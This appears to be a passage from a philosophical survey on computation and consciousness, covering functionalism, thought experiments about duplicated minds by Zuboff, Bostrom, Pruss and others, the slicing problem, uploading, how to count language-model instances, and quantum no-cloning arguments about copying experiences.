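Step 1 of that argument can be challenged because software can sort pictures by colour without anyone telling it which ones are red. The software seems to extract what many instances of red have in common without experiencing any of them. Lerchner replies that it has found only a dense region in a mathematical space, which would be a concept of red only if an experience of red tied the instances together. *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy* quotes the philosopher Alex Bogdan, who says this reply "risks deciding the issue by definition".

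The argument depends on what "concept" means. If only beings with experiences can have concepts, step 1 is true by definition, but step 2 needs a separate argument. In the lamp example, A is one of two states in which pressing the button has different results. People need concepts to think about these states, and they may need experience to acquire those concepts. But people also need concepts to think about digestion, and animals digested food long before anyone had a concept of it. Lerchner would say that digestion is a physical process and computation is not, but the argument was meant to prove that difference. If a concept is just a grouping that a system makes and uses, step 2 is easier to accept, but the software may have concepts without experiences.

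Lerchner answers the objection that his account puts a little interpreter inside the head by saying that the mapmaker is the whole living organism. Its metabolism, he says, divides its continuous surroundings into distinct states without any act of choice. But if an organism can do this through physical processes alone, without anyone interpreting the result, it is unclear why a circuit can't. Lerchner's reason is that the organism has experiences and the circuit does not, which is the point in dispute.

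Critics can make a similar charge of circularity against functionalism. Bishop and Nasuto describe an argument by Ganesh about the evidence that computation produces consciousness in different materials. Every uncontroversial case of consciousness is in a living thing, and anyone who counts a machine as conscious because it runs the right computation is applying functionalism, not testing it. Since the computations in conscious animals always occur in living bodies, we cannot learn from observing them whether the computation or the living body is responsible for consciousness. The weakness of Lerchner's argument is therefore not evidence for functionalism.

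### Bishop and Nasuto on mechanisms

Some philosophers try to define computation so that it needs no interpreter. On Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, a system's states count as different only if the system is organised to respond to them differently. Marcin Miłkowski adds that natural selection can determine what a mechanism in an organism is for. David Kaplan and Carl Craver hold that a good computational model must correspond to the mechanism it explains.

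Bishop and Nasuto argue that these accounts restrict the observer's choices without removing them. Natural selection favours a mechanism that helps an animal survive, but the same mechanism fits several computational descriptions, depending on how the observer divides up its states. *Author’s Reply to Frances Egan* raises the related difficulty that scientists use an idealized mathematical function to model how the visual system detects edges, so it is hard to say that the nervous system literally computes that function. The ideal gas law is a similar idealization, since it treats gas molecules as if they did not interact.

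An inexact or incomplete description can still describe something real. A gas has a pressure even if the gas law gives a slightly wrong value for it. In an example from Ma and Kanai, people can describe a heart as a pump, a gland or an electrical oscillator, and the heart is all three whichever description they choose.

Bishop and Nasuto's more general objection is that a computation is an abstract type. If a brain and a computer carry out the same computation, the computation can't be identical to either of them, so it must be a type they share. Adding physical requirements narrows the type but leaves it abstract. Kanai's slogan is "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." Bishop and Nasuto reply that each mechanism is concrete, but "the right organisation" is a type, and someone has to decide which mechanisms belong to it.

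This objection is close to the argument from particularity and has the same weakness. Gold is also a type, but nobody has to decide that the atoms in a lump of it have 79 protons. The objection would also count against Bishop and Nasuto's own theory, which holds that consciousness depends on self-producing metabolism, in which an organism continually makes and repairs its own parts and so has a stake in what happens to it. All living cells produce themselves this way, so self-producing metabolism is a type too.

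Their other objection to Kanai is stronger because it does not depend on types being abstract. Two systems might have the same pattern of causes and effects even though only one maintains itself. If experience requires having something at stake, only the one that maintains itself could have experiences. Bishop and Nasuto mention a robot that Nasuto and colleagues controlled with living rat nerve cells grown on electrodes. The cells received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands back, but Bishop and Nasuto report no sign that the system understood anything or had goals of its own. They conclude that living tissue is not enough without the organisation of a whole organism. The robot is weak evidence about experience, since nobody knows how to test whether a dish of cells has experiences.

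They also rely on mathematical work by Robert Rosen and Aloisius Louie, which they take to prove that adding parts to a mechanism one at a time cannot make it self-producing in this way. Even if that is right, it shows that organisms are organised differently from machines. It takes a further argument to show that experience depends on this difference.

Computers could still be conscious even if functionalism is false. Ron Chrisley compares the question to winning a Grand Prix in a McLaren. The team also needs a good driver and a good strategy, but the car may still be essential. Computation might similarly be one part of what produces an experience. Bishop and Nasuto answer that the physical processes alone would produce the experience, and that "computation" would only be our description of some of them. Their answer depends on the claim that a process never computes on its own.

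### States with the same future

Kanai and Ma try to identify a system's states without using labels at all. Their earlier theory, Canonical Functionalism, treats two states as the same if the system would behave identically from then on, whatever happened to it. Let w be any possible series of future inputs, and let b_x(w) be the output that the system would give after those inputs if it started in state x. Then

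x ~ y if and only if b_x(w) = b_y(w) for every w.

A ticket machine that has received two 50-pence coins may behave from then on exactly like one that has received a pound coin. If so, the theory merges these two states into one. Mathematicians call the result of merging all such states a quotient. Renaming the states does not change the quotient, so once we know what counts as an input and an output, it depends only on what the system would do.

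The drawback is that any two systems with the same complete input-output behaviour have the same quotient, even if one is a lookup table that stores the correct output for every possible series of inputs. A functionalist who relied on this quotient would have to say that a large enough table has the same experiences as the brain it imitates.

Kanai and Ma show the problem, and their solution, with a very small system. It has two internal variables, x and y, each either 0 or 1. At each step it receives an input u and follows the rules

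new x = old y

new y = old x ⊕ u,

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. The output is x. If both variables start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0, the outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. The system is recurrent, which means that its present state feeds back into its next one.

A lookup table could give the same outputs, although it would need 1,048,576 entries just for series of 20 inputs. So could an "unfolded" circuit, which has no feedback and uses new components for x and y at each step, up to some fixed number of steps. Merging states by their future outputs removes these differences. To restore them, Kanai and Ma also consider what would happen if someone reached inside the system and changed or measured its parts. Suppose someone tries to hold y at 0:

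| System | Effect of trying to hold y at 0 |
|---|---|
| Recurrent system | Holding one component keeps the output at 0 from the next step on |
| Unfolded circuit | Someone has to hold a different component for each step |
| Lookup table | No component plays the part of y |

Two states now count as the same only if they would respond identically to every input and every admissible intervention, and if every admissible measurement inside the system would give the same result. On this stricter test, the three systems have different structures. A lookup table would pass only if its parts affected one another as the parts of the original do, and it would then be more than a table. Kanai and Ma also require the parts responsible for the right responses to help produce the present state, which excludes idle machinery such as the motionless copies of Klara in Maudlin's Olympia.

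Their conclusion about consciousness is conditional. Let K(P) be the intrinsic causal-computational organisation of a system P, and let Q be a property relevant to consciousness. If Q is grounded in K, so that systems with the same organisation always have the same Q, and if a machine M realises the organisation of a conscious system B, then

Q(M) = Q(B).

Kanai and Ma acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. They claim that "it is only a simulation" is not a sufficient reason to deny that something is conscious. The critic must say which part of the organisation is missing, and the missing part could be biological. Kanai and Ma do not claim to have shown that consciousness is grounded in such organisation, or that any existing computer has the organisation of a human brain. They have worked out the mathematics only for systems with finitely many states that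 change in discrete steps and without chance.

A film of a brain or a file listing its connections would not meet the conditions, because neither goes through the right transitions. A computer running a simulation of the brain might meet them. Kanai and Ma would count the brain and the computer as two instances of one process, so their question is whether another experience of the same type can occur, not whether a particular experience can return.

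### Which differences matter

The test depends heavily on which interventions are allowed. If they include moving single atoms, a chip can never match a brain, and only a physical duplicate could. If they include only ordinary inputs, the lookup table passes again. Kanai and Ma say that the system's own organisation must determine which interventions count, but they accept that a system can be organised in several ways at different levels of detail, as the gate with three voltages is. They leave open which level matters for consciousness. Under integrated information theory, by contrast, only the level at which the theory's measure of integration is highest matters.

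Bishop and Nasuto are right that someone who talks about "the right organisation" has to say which organisation that is. But they hold that a system is conscious only if it *is* the relevant physical process and does not merely represent it. No two living brains go through exactly the same process, so Bishop and Nasuto must also say which differences matter.

Chandaria and colleagues ask which level of description matters for consciousness, and arrange theories of consciousness by the level that is critical in each. The five levels are behaviour, computation, internal causal structure, the whole organism, and the organism together with its environment.

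If a toothache depends on how nerve cells affect one another, it does so whatever anyone decides. Choosing a level of description therefore differs from choosing whether 5 volts in a gate means 1 or 0, since nothing about the gate makes either label correct. Finding out whether a toothache does depend on these interactions is difficult because scientists usually rely on what people report. Reports are outputs, and a recurrent system and a complete lookup table would give exactly the same ones.

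## What thought experiments about duplicate minds show

Suppose functionalists are right, and two computers in different cities run a program that produces a headache, going through exactly the same steps. The program runs twice, but it is less obvious that there are two headaches. The same question arises for two brains that are identical atom for atom. The thesis called Duplication implies that the brains have two experiences, while Unification implies that they share one. No observation could decide between these theses, because the brains would produce the same reports either way. Philosophers therefore use thought experiments to work out what else someone who accepts either thesis must believe.

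### Exchanging two brains piece by piece

Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, defended Unification with a thought experiment that first occurred to him in 1961, when he was starting high school. A scientist has put your brain at one end of an operating table and an exact duplicate at the other. Electrodes give both brains the stimulation that yours would have received if it had stayed in your head, so you notice nothing unusual. The scientist then exchanges the matter of the two brains:

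1. He swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the other, so quickly that the activity in both continues undisturbed. You have not moved to the other end of the table just because a quarter of your brain has.
2. He swaps the second, third and fourth quarters. Each swap is like the first, so none of them moves you.
3. The result differs only in its history from what he would have got by picking up the two whole brains and exchanging them.
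4. But exchanging the whole brains would have moved you.

Zuboff found it very implausible that a difference in history could determine which end of the table you are at. He concluded that there had only ever been one subject, having one experience in both brains.

Zuboff compared an experience to a novel. Two copies of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* contain one novel, with one character called Huck. In front of audiences, Zuboff cut two copies down the spine and exchanged their first halves. This mixed up the copies but did not change the novel. In his view, what we call a particular experience is really a type. The feeling that it is *this* experience, here and now, belongs to every instance of the type, as the setting of a novel belongs to every copy.

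Zuboff's argument assumes that there is always a definite answer to where you are. Suppose that two identical ships exchange planks until each consists of the other's timber. People might disagree about whether the ships had changed places, but nobody would conclude that there had only ever been one ship. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, similarly replies that each lump of brain matter has an experience throughout, so there are two experiences at every stage, whether we say that the brains traded places or that they traded matter. Zuboff's puzzle is about which subject is which, while Duplication is only about how many experiences there are. The comparison with a novel doesn't settle the matter either, because we could equally compare an experience to a reading of the novel, and two people who read it on the same evening do two readings.

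Later in the paper, Zuboff argues for a much more radical view, that there is only one subject in all conscious life. He imagines a button that temporarily disconnects the two halves of your brain, so that one half can enjoy a concert while the other studies for a dull course. He sees no good reason to say that you would have only one of these experiences, so he concludes that you would have both, although neither would include the other. He holds that immediacy alone makes an experience yours, and since every experience has it, every experience belongs to the same subject. On this view, neither copying a brain nor having a child adds a subject.

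Zuboff also has a statistical argument for the view that any conscious being would have been you. If your existence instead depended on one particular sperm cell out of 200 million, and on a similar accident for each of your ancestors, it was extremely improbable. If Zuboff's view is right, it was no accident. He compares you to a sleeper who is visited by one of two aunts, and whose mother will wake them only if the aunt learns by phone that a bookshop has *Huckleberry Finn*. One aunt would make the shop search everywhere, while the other would ask only about the book nearest the phone. A sleeper who wakes up should infer that the first aunt rang. But the sleeper exists whether or not they are woken. Before your conception, nobody was waiting to find out whether you would be born, so it is unclear that your existence is a lucky result that needs explaining.

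### Copying a brain in pain

Bostrom separates the question of how many experiences exist from questions about personal identity. One person might have two matching experiences at once, and two people might share a single experience. He expects some physicalists to call the question merely verbal, because everyone agrees about the physical facts. He replies that it affects what we should do and believe.

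Suppose someone is deciding whether to copy a brain in severe pain. Under Duplication, the copy adds a second severe pain, which is a strong reason not to make it. Under Unification, the amount of pain stays the same, so making the copy seems harmless. Unification would also imply that torturing someone adds no pain if an exact copy of the victim's resulting brain state already exists elsewhere.

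Random physical processes have some tiny chance of producing a human brain in any possible state, so an infinite universe would almost certainly contain every such state, whatever we did. Bostrom thought the cosmological evidence made an infinite universe quite likely. If Unification, the view that duplicate brains in the same state produce only one experience, were also true, every possible human experience would occur and nobody could cause or prevent any of them. Bostrom considers it much more plausible that we can affect what experiences there are, so he rejects Unification.

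This shows that Unification would be very inconvenient, but not that it is false. A defender could say that ethics should count the brains in which a pain occurs as well as the pains. Bostrom expects such replies to be less natural than accepting Duplication. But counting pains in an infinite universe is awkward under Duplication too, because if there are already infinitely many headaches of one type, another does not increase the total. The advantage of Duplication is that whoever makes the copy at least causes a particular pain that would not otherwise have occurred.

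Bostrom also appeals to intuition. Under Unification, he says, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain in the universe has ever been in, and stop at 10:34, when it enters a sequence of states that has already occurred elsewhere. Defenders of Unification can describe this case differently. Zuboff would say that the experience occurs in both your brain and the distant one, as a novel exists in each of its copies, so neither brain stops producing experience.

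### Observers who measure a temperature

Bostrom's other main argument concerns evidence. Astronomers have measured the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, a faint glow that fills the universe, at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero (2.7 K). In a universe that contains every possible human experience, some observers seem to see a reading of 3.1 K, because their instruments are faulty or they are deceived in some other way. Knowing only that somebody sees 2.7 K is therefore no evidence about the temperature, because somebody would see it whatever the temperature was.

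Bostrom's solution is to consider how common each observation is. We should reason roughly as if our own observation had been picked at random from all the observations of this kind that occur. Simplified to these two readings, the share of observers' experiences that show 2.7 K would be:

| | If the radiation is at 2.7 K | If the radiation is at 3.1 K |
|---|---|---|
| Under Duplication | almost all | almost none |
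| Under Unification | about half | about half |

Under Duplication, seeing a reading of 2.7 K is strong evidence that the temperature is 2.7 K. Under Unification, each fully specific experience occurs exactly once, however many brains have it. There are presumably as many possible ways of experiencing a reading of 2.7 K as a reading of 3.1 K, so seeing 2.7 K is no evidence about the temperature. This would be true even if there were more possible ways of experiencing a reading of 2.7 K, because there would be just as many of them if the temperature were 3.1 K.

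The argument works only if all possible observations occur. In a small universe, where perhaps nobody ever misreads the temperature as 3.1 K, Unification would not undermine the evidence in this way. A defender of Unification could also weight each experience according to how many brains it occurs in. The evidence would then work normally, but the number of brains would have the same role as the number of experiences under Duplication, so the two theses would differ much less.

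### Splitting a computer's wires

If copying a mind adds an experience, there should be a point at which the new experience begins. To look for it, Bostrom assumes that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious. The program simulates a mind together with its surroundings, so two computers that start in the same state stay exactly in step. He then turns one computer into two by splitting its wires lengthwise:

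1. Current flows along a copper wire.
2. Someone imagines a plane running along the middle of the wire. As it happens, no current crosses this plane.
3. Someone inserts a thin sheet of insulation where the plane was.
4. Someone cuts through the insulation and moves the two halves of the wire far apart.

The same steps work for logic gates and memory registers, so the result is two complete computers. The strength of the current is irrelevant to the computation, but Bostrom also adjusts the power supply at step 4 so that each computer has the original's current and voltage.

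Under Duplication, there is one stream of experience at step 1 and two after step 4. Imagining a dividing plane cannot have created the second stream, and step 4 only separates two circuits that already work independently. Bostrom therefore places the change at step 3, when the insulation goes in. Before that, if the upper half of the wire were blocked, current would flow around the blockage through the lower half. Afterwards it can't, and each half could respond to its own inputs.

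However, the insulation lies where no current was flowing, so it changes only what would have happened in other circumstances. Maudlin doubted that a toothache could depend on an idle strip of metal, and here an idle sheet of insulation has to produce a second stream of experience. Someone who thinks that only actual activity matters might say that each half of the wire already had its own experience at step 1. But current was also flowing through each quarter and eighth of the wire, so it is hard to see why there would have been only two experiences. Unification avoids this difficulty because, on that view, there is only one experience throughout.

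### Fractions of an experience

Step 3 can also happen gradually, for example by insulating one component after another. At first only single logic gates have a duplicate, and the outputs of each pair merge again immediately. A single gate is far too simple to have an experience, so no experience is duplicated yet. As the duplicated stretches of circuit grow, some of them would be enough to produce part of the original experience. That part then exists twice, while the rest exists once. Bostrom does not find this very puzzling.

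The other way is to put an insulating sheet, at first too thin to block any current, through the whole computer and slowly thicken it. Bostrom treats an imperfect insulator as a device that lets a signal cross with probability P, which falls from 1 to 0 as the sheet thickens. Suppose P is still high but, by an extraordinary coincidence, no signal crosses during the whole run. The two halves have then behaved like two separate computers, and it is unclear whether there have been two experiences.

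A single computer with unreliable parts raises the same problem. Imagine that each logic gate gives the right output with a probability of 0.99. The chance of getting 1,000 steps right in a row is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000, and a program for a mind would need vastly more steps than that. But such a run is possible, and the machine would then go through exactly the states that a reliable computer would.

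There is sometimes a clear answer to whether a machine really ran a program or only mimicked it. If each gate has a reliable core that chance occasionally disables, we can check whether any core was disabled during the run. The machine really ran the program if none was, and only mimicked it if some were and their random outputs happened to be right. The case is harder when the gates have no reliable core, only a tendency to give the right output. We can imagine a series of these machines, ranging from an ordinary computer to a collection of pure randomisers, in which every machine happens to complete the run.

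The experience can't disappear bit by bit along this series of machines, because all the parts of any one machine are equally unreliable. Bostrom thinks it implausible that the experience disappears all at once at some exact level of reliability, so he concludes that its quantity declines. A machine might have 0.85 of an experience, or a pain might fall from 1 unit to 0.3 without feeling any different. There would be less pain in the same sense that there is less when one person has a certain pain than when two people do.

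Chalmers's fading qualia argument assumes that a person would notice if their experience of red faded. But if the experience faded only in quantity, the red would look as vivid as ever, so the person would have nothing to notice. Bostrom adds that this gap weakens one argument that chips can support experience but does not show that they cannot.

The series of machines shows only that there is no sharp boundary. A man losing his hair does not become bald at an exact moment, but we don't call him 0.85 of a bald man. We could similarly say that some of the machines neither definitely have the experience nor definitely lack it. Bostrom considers this answer and suggests that fractions would make our present concept more precise. He doesn't explain how to calculate the fraction from the reliability of the gates, so for now the added precision is in name only.

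### Three minds where there should be two

In *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, Pruss (2004) argues that functionalists get the number of minds wrong even in the simplest case. He describes a functional system as a set of boxes, each with inputs, outputs and internal states. Functionalism, as he defines it, implies that any system organised like a mind, box for box, is also a mind. Suppose the universe contains one conscious mind, A, and someone makes a duplicate, A\*, so far away that neither affects how the other works. There should now be two minds.

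Pruss then pairs each box in A with its duplicate in A\*, and treats each pair as a single scattered box. A pair is in state s when both members are in state s, and it counts as broken when their states differ. The pairs form another system, A\*\*. Since duplicate boxes are always in the same state, no pair is ever broken, and A\*\* goes through the same sequence of states as A under the same rules. Functionalism therefore implies that A\*\* is a third mind.

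The push-button lamp is a simpler example. If two such lamps always receive the same presses, we can call the pair "on" when both are lit and "off" when both are dark. Each press switches the pair between on and off, just as it does with a single lamp.

A functionalist might say that one mind can't be part of another. But if being part of A\*\* stops A from being a mind, it must stop A\* too, which leaves one mind instead of two. And if containing other minds stops A\*\* from being a mind, a case that functionalists ought to accept becomes a problem. Pruss imagines replacing a tiny part of his brain with a conscious homunculus who reliably does that part's simple job. Pruss would presumably go on thinking, although his mind now contained another.

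A more natural objection is that A\*\* is just two systems, because its halves don't interact. Pruss replies that functionalists aren't supposed to care what goes on inside a box. When one computer emulates another, for example, the software may spread a single box of the original machine over several memory chips. He also tries linking A and A\* so that they always receive the same inputs and send the same outputs. If someone did this to two people who were already seeing the same things and moving the same way, we would not expect a third person to appear.

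The definition of "broken" also looks suspicious. If A and A\* fell out of step, both would go on working, and A\*\* would count as broken only because Pruss defined it that way. Kanai and Ma require computational states to correspond to distinctions that have effects inside the system, which might exclude A\*\*. Pruss responds by adding a watcher, Black, who will blow up both A and A\* if any pair of boxes ever differs. A mismatch would then have a drastic effect, but none ever occurs, so Black never does anything. Pruss finds it absurd that Black could create a mind just by watching. If each pair of boxes had its own watcher and one watcher fell asleep, it would be hard to say whether the extra mind had vanished.

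Someone who accepts Unification might count A, A\* and A\*\* as one mind. Pruss objects that A and A\* could later think different thoughts. If they are one mind today, and each remains the mind it is today, they will still be one mind when their thoughts differ. Zuboff would accept that conclusion. But the objection applies only to minds that last through time. Unification requires only that two brains share one experience while they match, so they could share an experience on Monday and have different ones on Tuesday, when they no longer match.

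Pruss admits that his argument does not cover systems that work partly by chance. If a box enters one of two states at random, two independent copies will be in different states half the time, so the pair doesn't behave like a single box. Functionalists can use this exception to avoid his conclusion, but only if every possible conscious machine must contain some randomness, which is a strong claim.

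Other views about the mind have a similar difficulty. A brain minus one atom would still be enough for a headache, and that slightly smaller object is already inside the skull along with the whole brain. Anyone who thinks brains have headaches needs a reason not to count both. Pruss has shown that functionalists need a rule about which overlapping systems to count, but his argument leaves open whether a machine with the right organisation would have experience.

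### Slicing a water computer

Bostrom splits his computer once, and the halves stay apart. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2022), in *The “Slicing Problem” for Computational Theories of Consciousness*, published in the journal Open Philosophy, describe a computer that someone could split and rejoin with a button. It works with water. A stream in a pipe stands for 1 and an empty pipe for 0. In an AND gate, two streams that arrive together collide and fall into an output pipe, while a single stream shoots past it into a drain. Exchanging the output and the drain gives an XOR gate, whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Combining the two produces

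NAND(a, b) = XOR(1, AND(a, b)),

and engineers can build any logic circuit out of NAND gates.

The pipes and gates have some depth, but the computation doesn't depend on it. A thin sheet can therefore slide in along the direction of flow and divide every stream into front and back halves. Each half is then a complete computer doing the same computation. Food colouring added to the front would never reach the back. Pressing the button again withdraws the sheet, and the streams merge. The amount of water stays the same throughout.

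If the computation is enough for consciousness, there are two possible conclusions. Bostrom's Duplication supports what Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call the token interpretation, on which each half has its own experience. Pressing the button then doubles the number of experiences, and further sheets could multiply it again until the streams became too thin to work. They call this a "consciousness-multiplying exploit". On the type interpretation, which corresponds to Unification, there is still only one experience after the slice, because both halves do the same computation.

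They argue that the type interpretation does not remove the exploit. Suppose someone changes the back half very slightly. If any difference creates a second experience, then a trivial change has the same effect that the sheet had on the token interpretation. If the second experience appears only when the difference reaches some threshold, then a trivial change at the threshold has that effect. The remaining option is that the second experience arrives by degrees, but then it is unclear which half contributes the extra fraction, and what it would be like for one experience to be partly separate from another.

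The type interpretation also has a strange ethical consequence. If Alice, Bob and Carol are suffering in slightly different ways, altering their brains until all three match exactly would leave one suffering subject instead of three. It might even seem right to make one of them suffer more to achieve this. On the token interpretation, someone who withdraws the sheet ends a separate experience and might have wronged its subject, perhaps seriously. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy compare this with general anaesthesia, which most people don't regard as wrong in itself.

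The slicing problem is more serious if we expect the amount of experience to depend on the amount of matter. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that many people have this intuition, as if something were conserved. They favour theories that identify consciousness with a physical field, because slicing a field would leave each part with less energy. But their own example of anaesthesia counts against a simple conservation principle, since a patient's experience can stop and restart with no real change in the brain's mass. Counting runs also gives the same result as the token interpretation, without any assumption about consciousness. There is one run before the slice and two after it, and nobody finds that paradoxical.

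### What a copy adds

Under either thesis, a perfect copy of a brain, if physics allows one, has an experience that feels exactly like the original's. Under Duplication, data could at most produce a new instance of the same type of experience. If someone used a complete record of your headache to run a conscious simulation, the simulation would produce a second headache, however accurate the record was. An exact biological copy of your brain would do the same.

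Under Unification, a perfect copy adds no token experience, because the experience that occurs in it is the original one. An experience can then be reproduced in the most demanding sense, but doing so achieves nothing while the original is still going on. Zuboff thought that the same experience could also occur again billions of years later. Anyone who agrees must reject the premise that every experience happens only once, and Kim's rule that events at different times are different events. The case for Unification seems too weak to justify this, since the brain-swapping argument is about which subject is which. Bostrom's case for Duplication is stronger, but it mostly appeals to the unwelcome consequences of Unification.

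Neither Zuboff nor Bostrom tries to prove that a computer can have experiences. Zuboff starts with two conscious brains, and Bostrom assumes a conscious computer in his thought experiment about wires.

Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, applies the distinction between types and tokens to whole people. Uploading means destructively scanning a person's brain and using the information to run a computer that thinks and feels as the person did. Walker assumes that this would work and asks whether the person survives. He concludes that uploading preserves type identity but not token identity. Shakespeare's handwritten manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but the play survives in copies. Similarly, a thousand uploads of one scan would be a thousand tokens of one type of person, and none would be the original token.

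Walker thinks losing the token is a real loss but might be worth accepting. In his main example, you will have a severe stroke within twelve hours, and aliens offer to replace you with a healthy replica that has all your memories. Only one of the two can survive. Most of the people Walker asked preferred the replica, even though most of the students and friends he asked about an ordinary teletransporter, which destroys the traveller and builds a copy on Mars, would not step into it. Schneider denies that the android Data would survive by uploading, but could accept Walker's whole account of which types and tokens exist. They disagree about whether someone survives if their type continues.

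Professional philosophers are also divided about this. The 2020 PhilPapers survey, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, asked whether a person would survive a teletransporter that rebuilds them from new matter. About 40 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards death, and about 35 per cent survival. Asked about replacing the brain with a digital emulation, a little over half chose death and about a quarter chose survival. Like Schneider's argument, these answers concern survival, not whether the result would have experiences.

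Language models, the programs behind chatbots, raise a practical version of the counting problem. A company can use one set of weights, the numbers that training produces, to hold a huge number of conversations at once. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user is talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain that the hardware is a poor candidate because successive parts of one conversation may run on machines in New York, Texas and California, and a single processor may handle several conversations at the same time. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, so there is no lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that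 a model also carries forward a great deal of internal information about the earlier words. The weights are data that all the conversations share, while each thread has its own history, as a run does. Chalmers attributes only "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to these entities, so counting them by threads does not commit him to saying that any of them have experiences.

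## Whether physics allows a conscious state to be copied

Zuboff and Bostrom imagined brains that match atom for atom, but did not ask whether anyone could make such a pair. If physics rules this out, the argument from particularity gains a new premise, that an experience can't be repeated because the physical state it depends on can't be. James's claim about the ever-changing brain concerned only one brain at different times. Quantum mechanics includes a theorem about making a second system match a first, and several writers have connected it with consciousness.

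### The no-cloning theorem

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can also be in a superposition of the two, written as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The numbers α and β can vary continuously, and the squares of their sizes are the probabilities that a measurement will give 0 or 1. The measurement gives only one of these results and destroys the rest of the information about α and β, so nobody can discover the state of a single unknown qubit by measuring it.

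According to the no-cloning theorem, no device can copy an arbitrary unknown state either. The proof uses the overlap of two states, ⟨a|b⟩, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if a measurement can always tell them apart. Suppose that one device could copy both a and b onto a blank system:

a, blank → a, a

b, blank → b, b.

The overlap of two pairs is the product of the overlaps of their members. Before the copying, the overlap between the first case and the second is ⟨a|b⟩ × 1, because the blank is the same in both. Afterwards it is ⟨a|b⟩ × ⟨a|b⟩. But the laws of quantum mechanics never change the overlap between two possible states of an isolated system, so

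⟨a|b⟩ = ⟨a|b⟩².

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. The device can therefore copy two different states only if they are perfectly distinguishable.

### What the theorem leaves possible

The ones and zeros in a computer file are perfectly distinguishable, so the no-cloning theorem doesn't prevent anyone from copying them. The theorem also applies only to unknown states. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that anyone who knows the procedure that prepared a state can run it again. Nor does the theorem imply that any state occurs only once. Two hydrogen atoms, for example, can both be in their lowest-energy state without either being copied from the other.

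Quantum teleportation can send a qubit's unknown state elsewhere. The sender and receiver each start with one particle of an entangled pair, whose joint state can't be described as a separate state for each particle. The sender measures the qubit together with their particle and transmits the result as ordinary bits. The receiver uses the bits to put their own particle into the qubit's original state. The measurement destroys the original state, and each qubit teleported uses up one entangled pair.

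Aaronson thinks this bears on the puzzles about teletransporters. If an ordinary scan leaves the traveller unharmed, someone has to decide what to do with the original. Quantum teleportation avoids this problem because sending the state destroys the original.

Teleportation shows a difference between quantum states and data. The transmitted bits are data that anyone can copy, but the receiver can use them to rebuild the state only once, and only with the entangled particle. The state ends up in different matter, so a quantum state that cannot be copied is still not tied to one piece of matter. It is more like a property than an individual thing.

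### Aaronson on copying minds

Aaronson became interested in uncopyable minds because of the puzzles that copies create. In one, which he adapts from Bostrom, you are under anaesthetic while someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a thousand copies of you wake in identical white rooms; if tails, only you wake, also in a white room. On waking, you might say that heads and tails are equally likely. But suppose that after heads, 999 of the thousand rooms are blue instead. If you start from even odds, waking in a white room then makes tails a thousand times more likely than heads, which many people find unacceptable.

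Aaronson thinks we could avoid such difficulties only if minds, unlike programs, cannot be copied perfectly. He adds that the difficulties are not evidence that minds cannot be copied this way, since the universe has no tendency "to cater to human philosophical prejudices".

He considers the evidence overwhelming that, at the scale neuroscientists mostly study, the brain computes and stores information classically, so his proposal does not make it a quantum computer. But an event as small as a single photon shifting a few molecules near a channel in a nerve cell's membrane might make the cell fire and eventually lead the person to a different decision. If nobody could learn the photon's state without destroying it, nobody could predict the decision, or perhaps even its probability.

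Aaronson calls qubits that would play this role "freebits". Their unpredictability has to go back to the beginning of the universe. If a laser produced the photon, for example, someone could have measured the laser instead. Radiation left over from the early universe is a possible source, but he notes that a person deep in a mine would be shielded from it. He does not know whether freebits exist, and accepts that the proposal would be false if every qubit could be traced to a measurable classical cause.

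Freebits would affect what a person does next, which matters for free will and perhaps for identity, but it is less clear that they would affect what an experience is like. A copy of you that lacked the right freebits might have a headache exactly like yours today and still choose a different lunch tomorrow. Freebits would prevent anyone from reproducing that type of headache only if they affected the headache itself.

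### Experience as a quantum state

D'Ariano and Faggin (2020), in *Hard Problem and Free Will*, propose that it does, because they hold that an experience simply is the quantum state of a system, as that system feels it. Their main argument runs:

1. Nobody else can share my experience, even in principle.
2. If someone could read information without disturbing it, they could copy it and share it.
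3. Only classical information can always be read without disturbance.
4. So experience consists of non-classical information, and quantum theory is the best-known theory of such information.

They add that an experience is always definite. Even seeing a blurred coin is a definite experience of a blur. An experience must therefore correspond to a pure state, meaning one specified as fully as quantum mechanics allows. A mixed state describes what an outsider knows, as when someone assigns equal chances to heads and tails because the coin is hidden under another person's hand.

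The argument depends on using "share" in two senses. Suppose a brain were entirely classical, and a scientist had a perfect record of its state during a headache. The scientist could give the record to everyone, but reading it wouldn't give anyone a headache. Knowing a state differs from being in it, so experiences could be private even if the states behind them were easy to copy. *Quantum information theoretic approach to the mind-brain problem* (2020) similarly argues that we can't communicate what experiences are like because quantum information can't be converted into classical information. But the reader blind from birth would have the same trouble learning what seeing is like from a complete classical description of a sighted person's brain.

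D'Ariano and Faggin's theory also allows data to reproduce an experience approximately. In their model, quantum memory fades within about a second, so long-term memory must be classical. Remembering an experience means using this stored data to prepare roughly the original quantum state again. They give a limit on the average accuracy:

F = (M + 1)/(M + d).

Here F is the fidelity, which is 1 for a perfect match, M is the number of copies of the original state available to measure, and d is the dimension of the system, which is 2 for one qubit and doubles with each additional qubit. For one qubit, F is at most 2/3 with one copy and at most 0.9 with eight.

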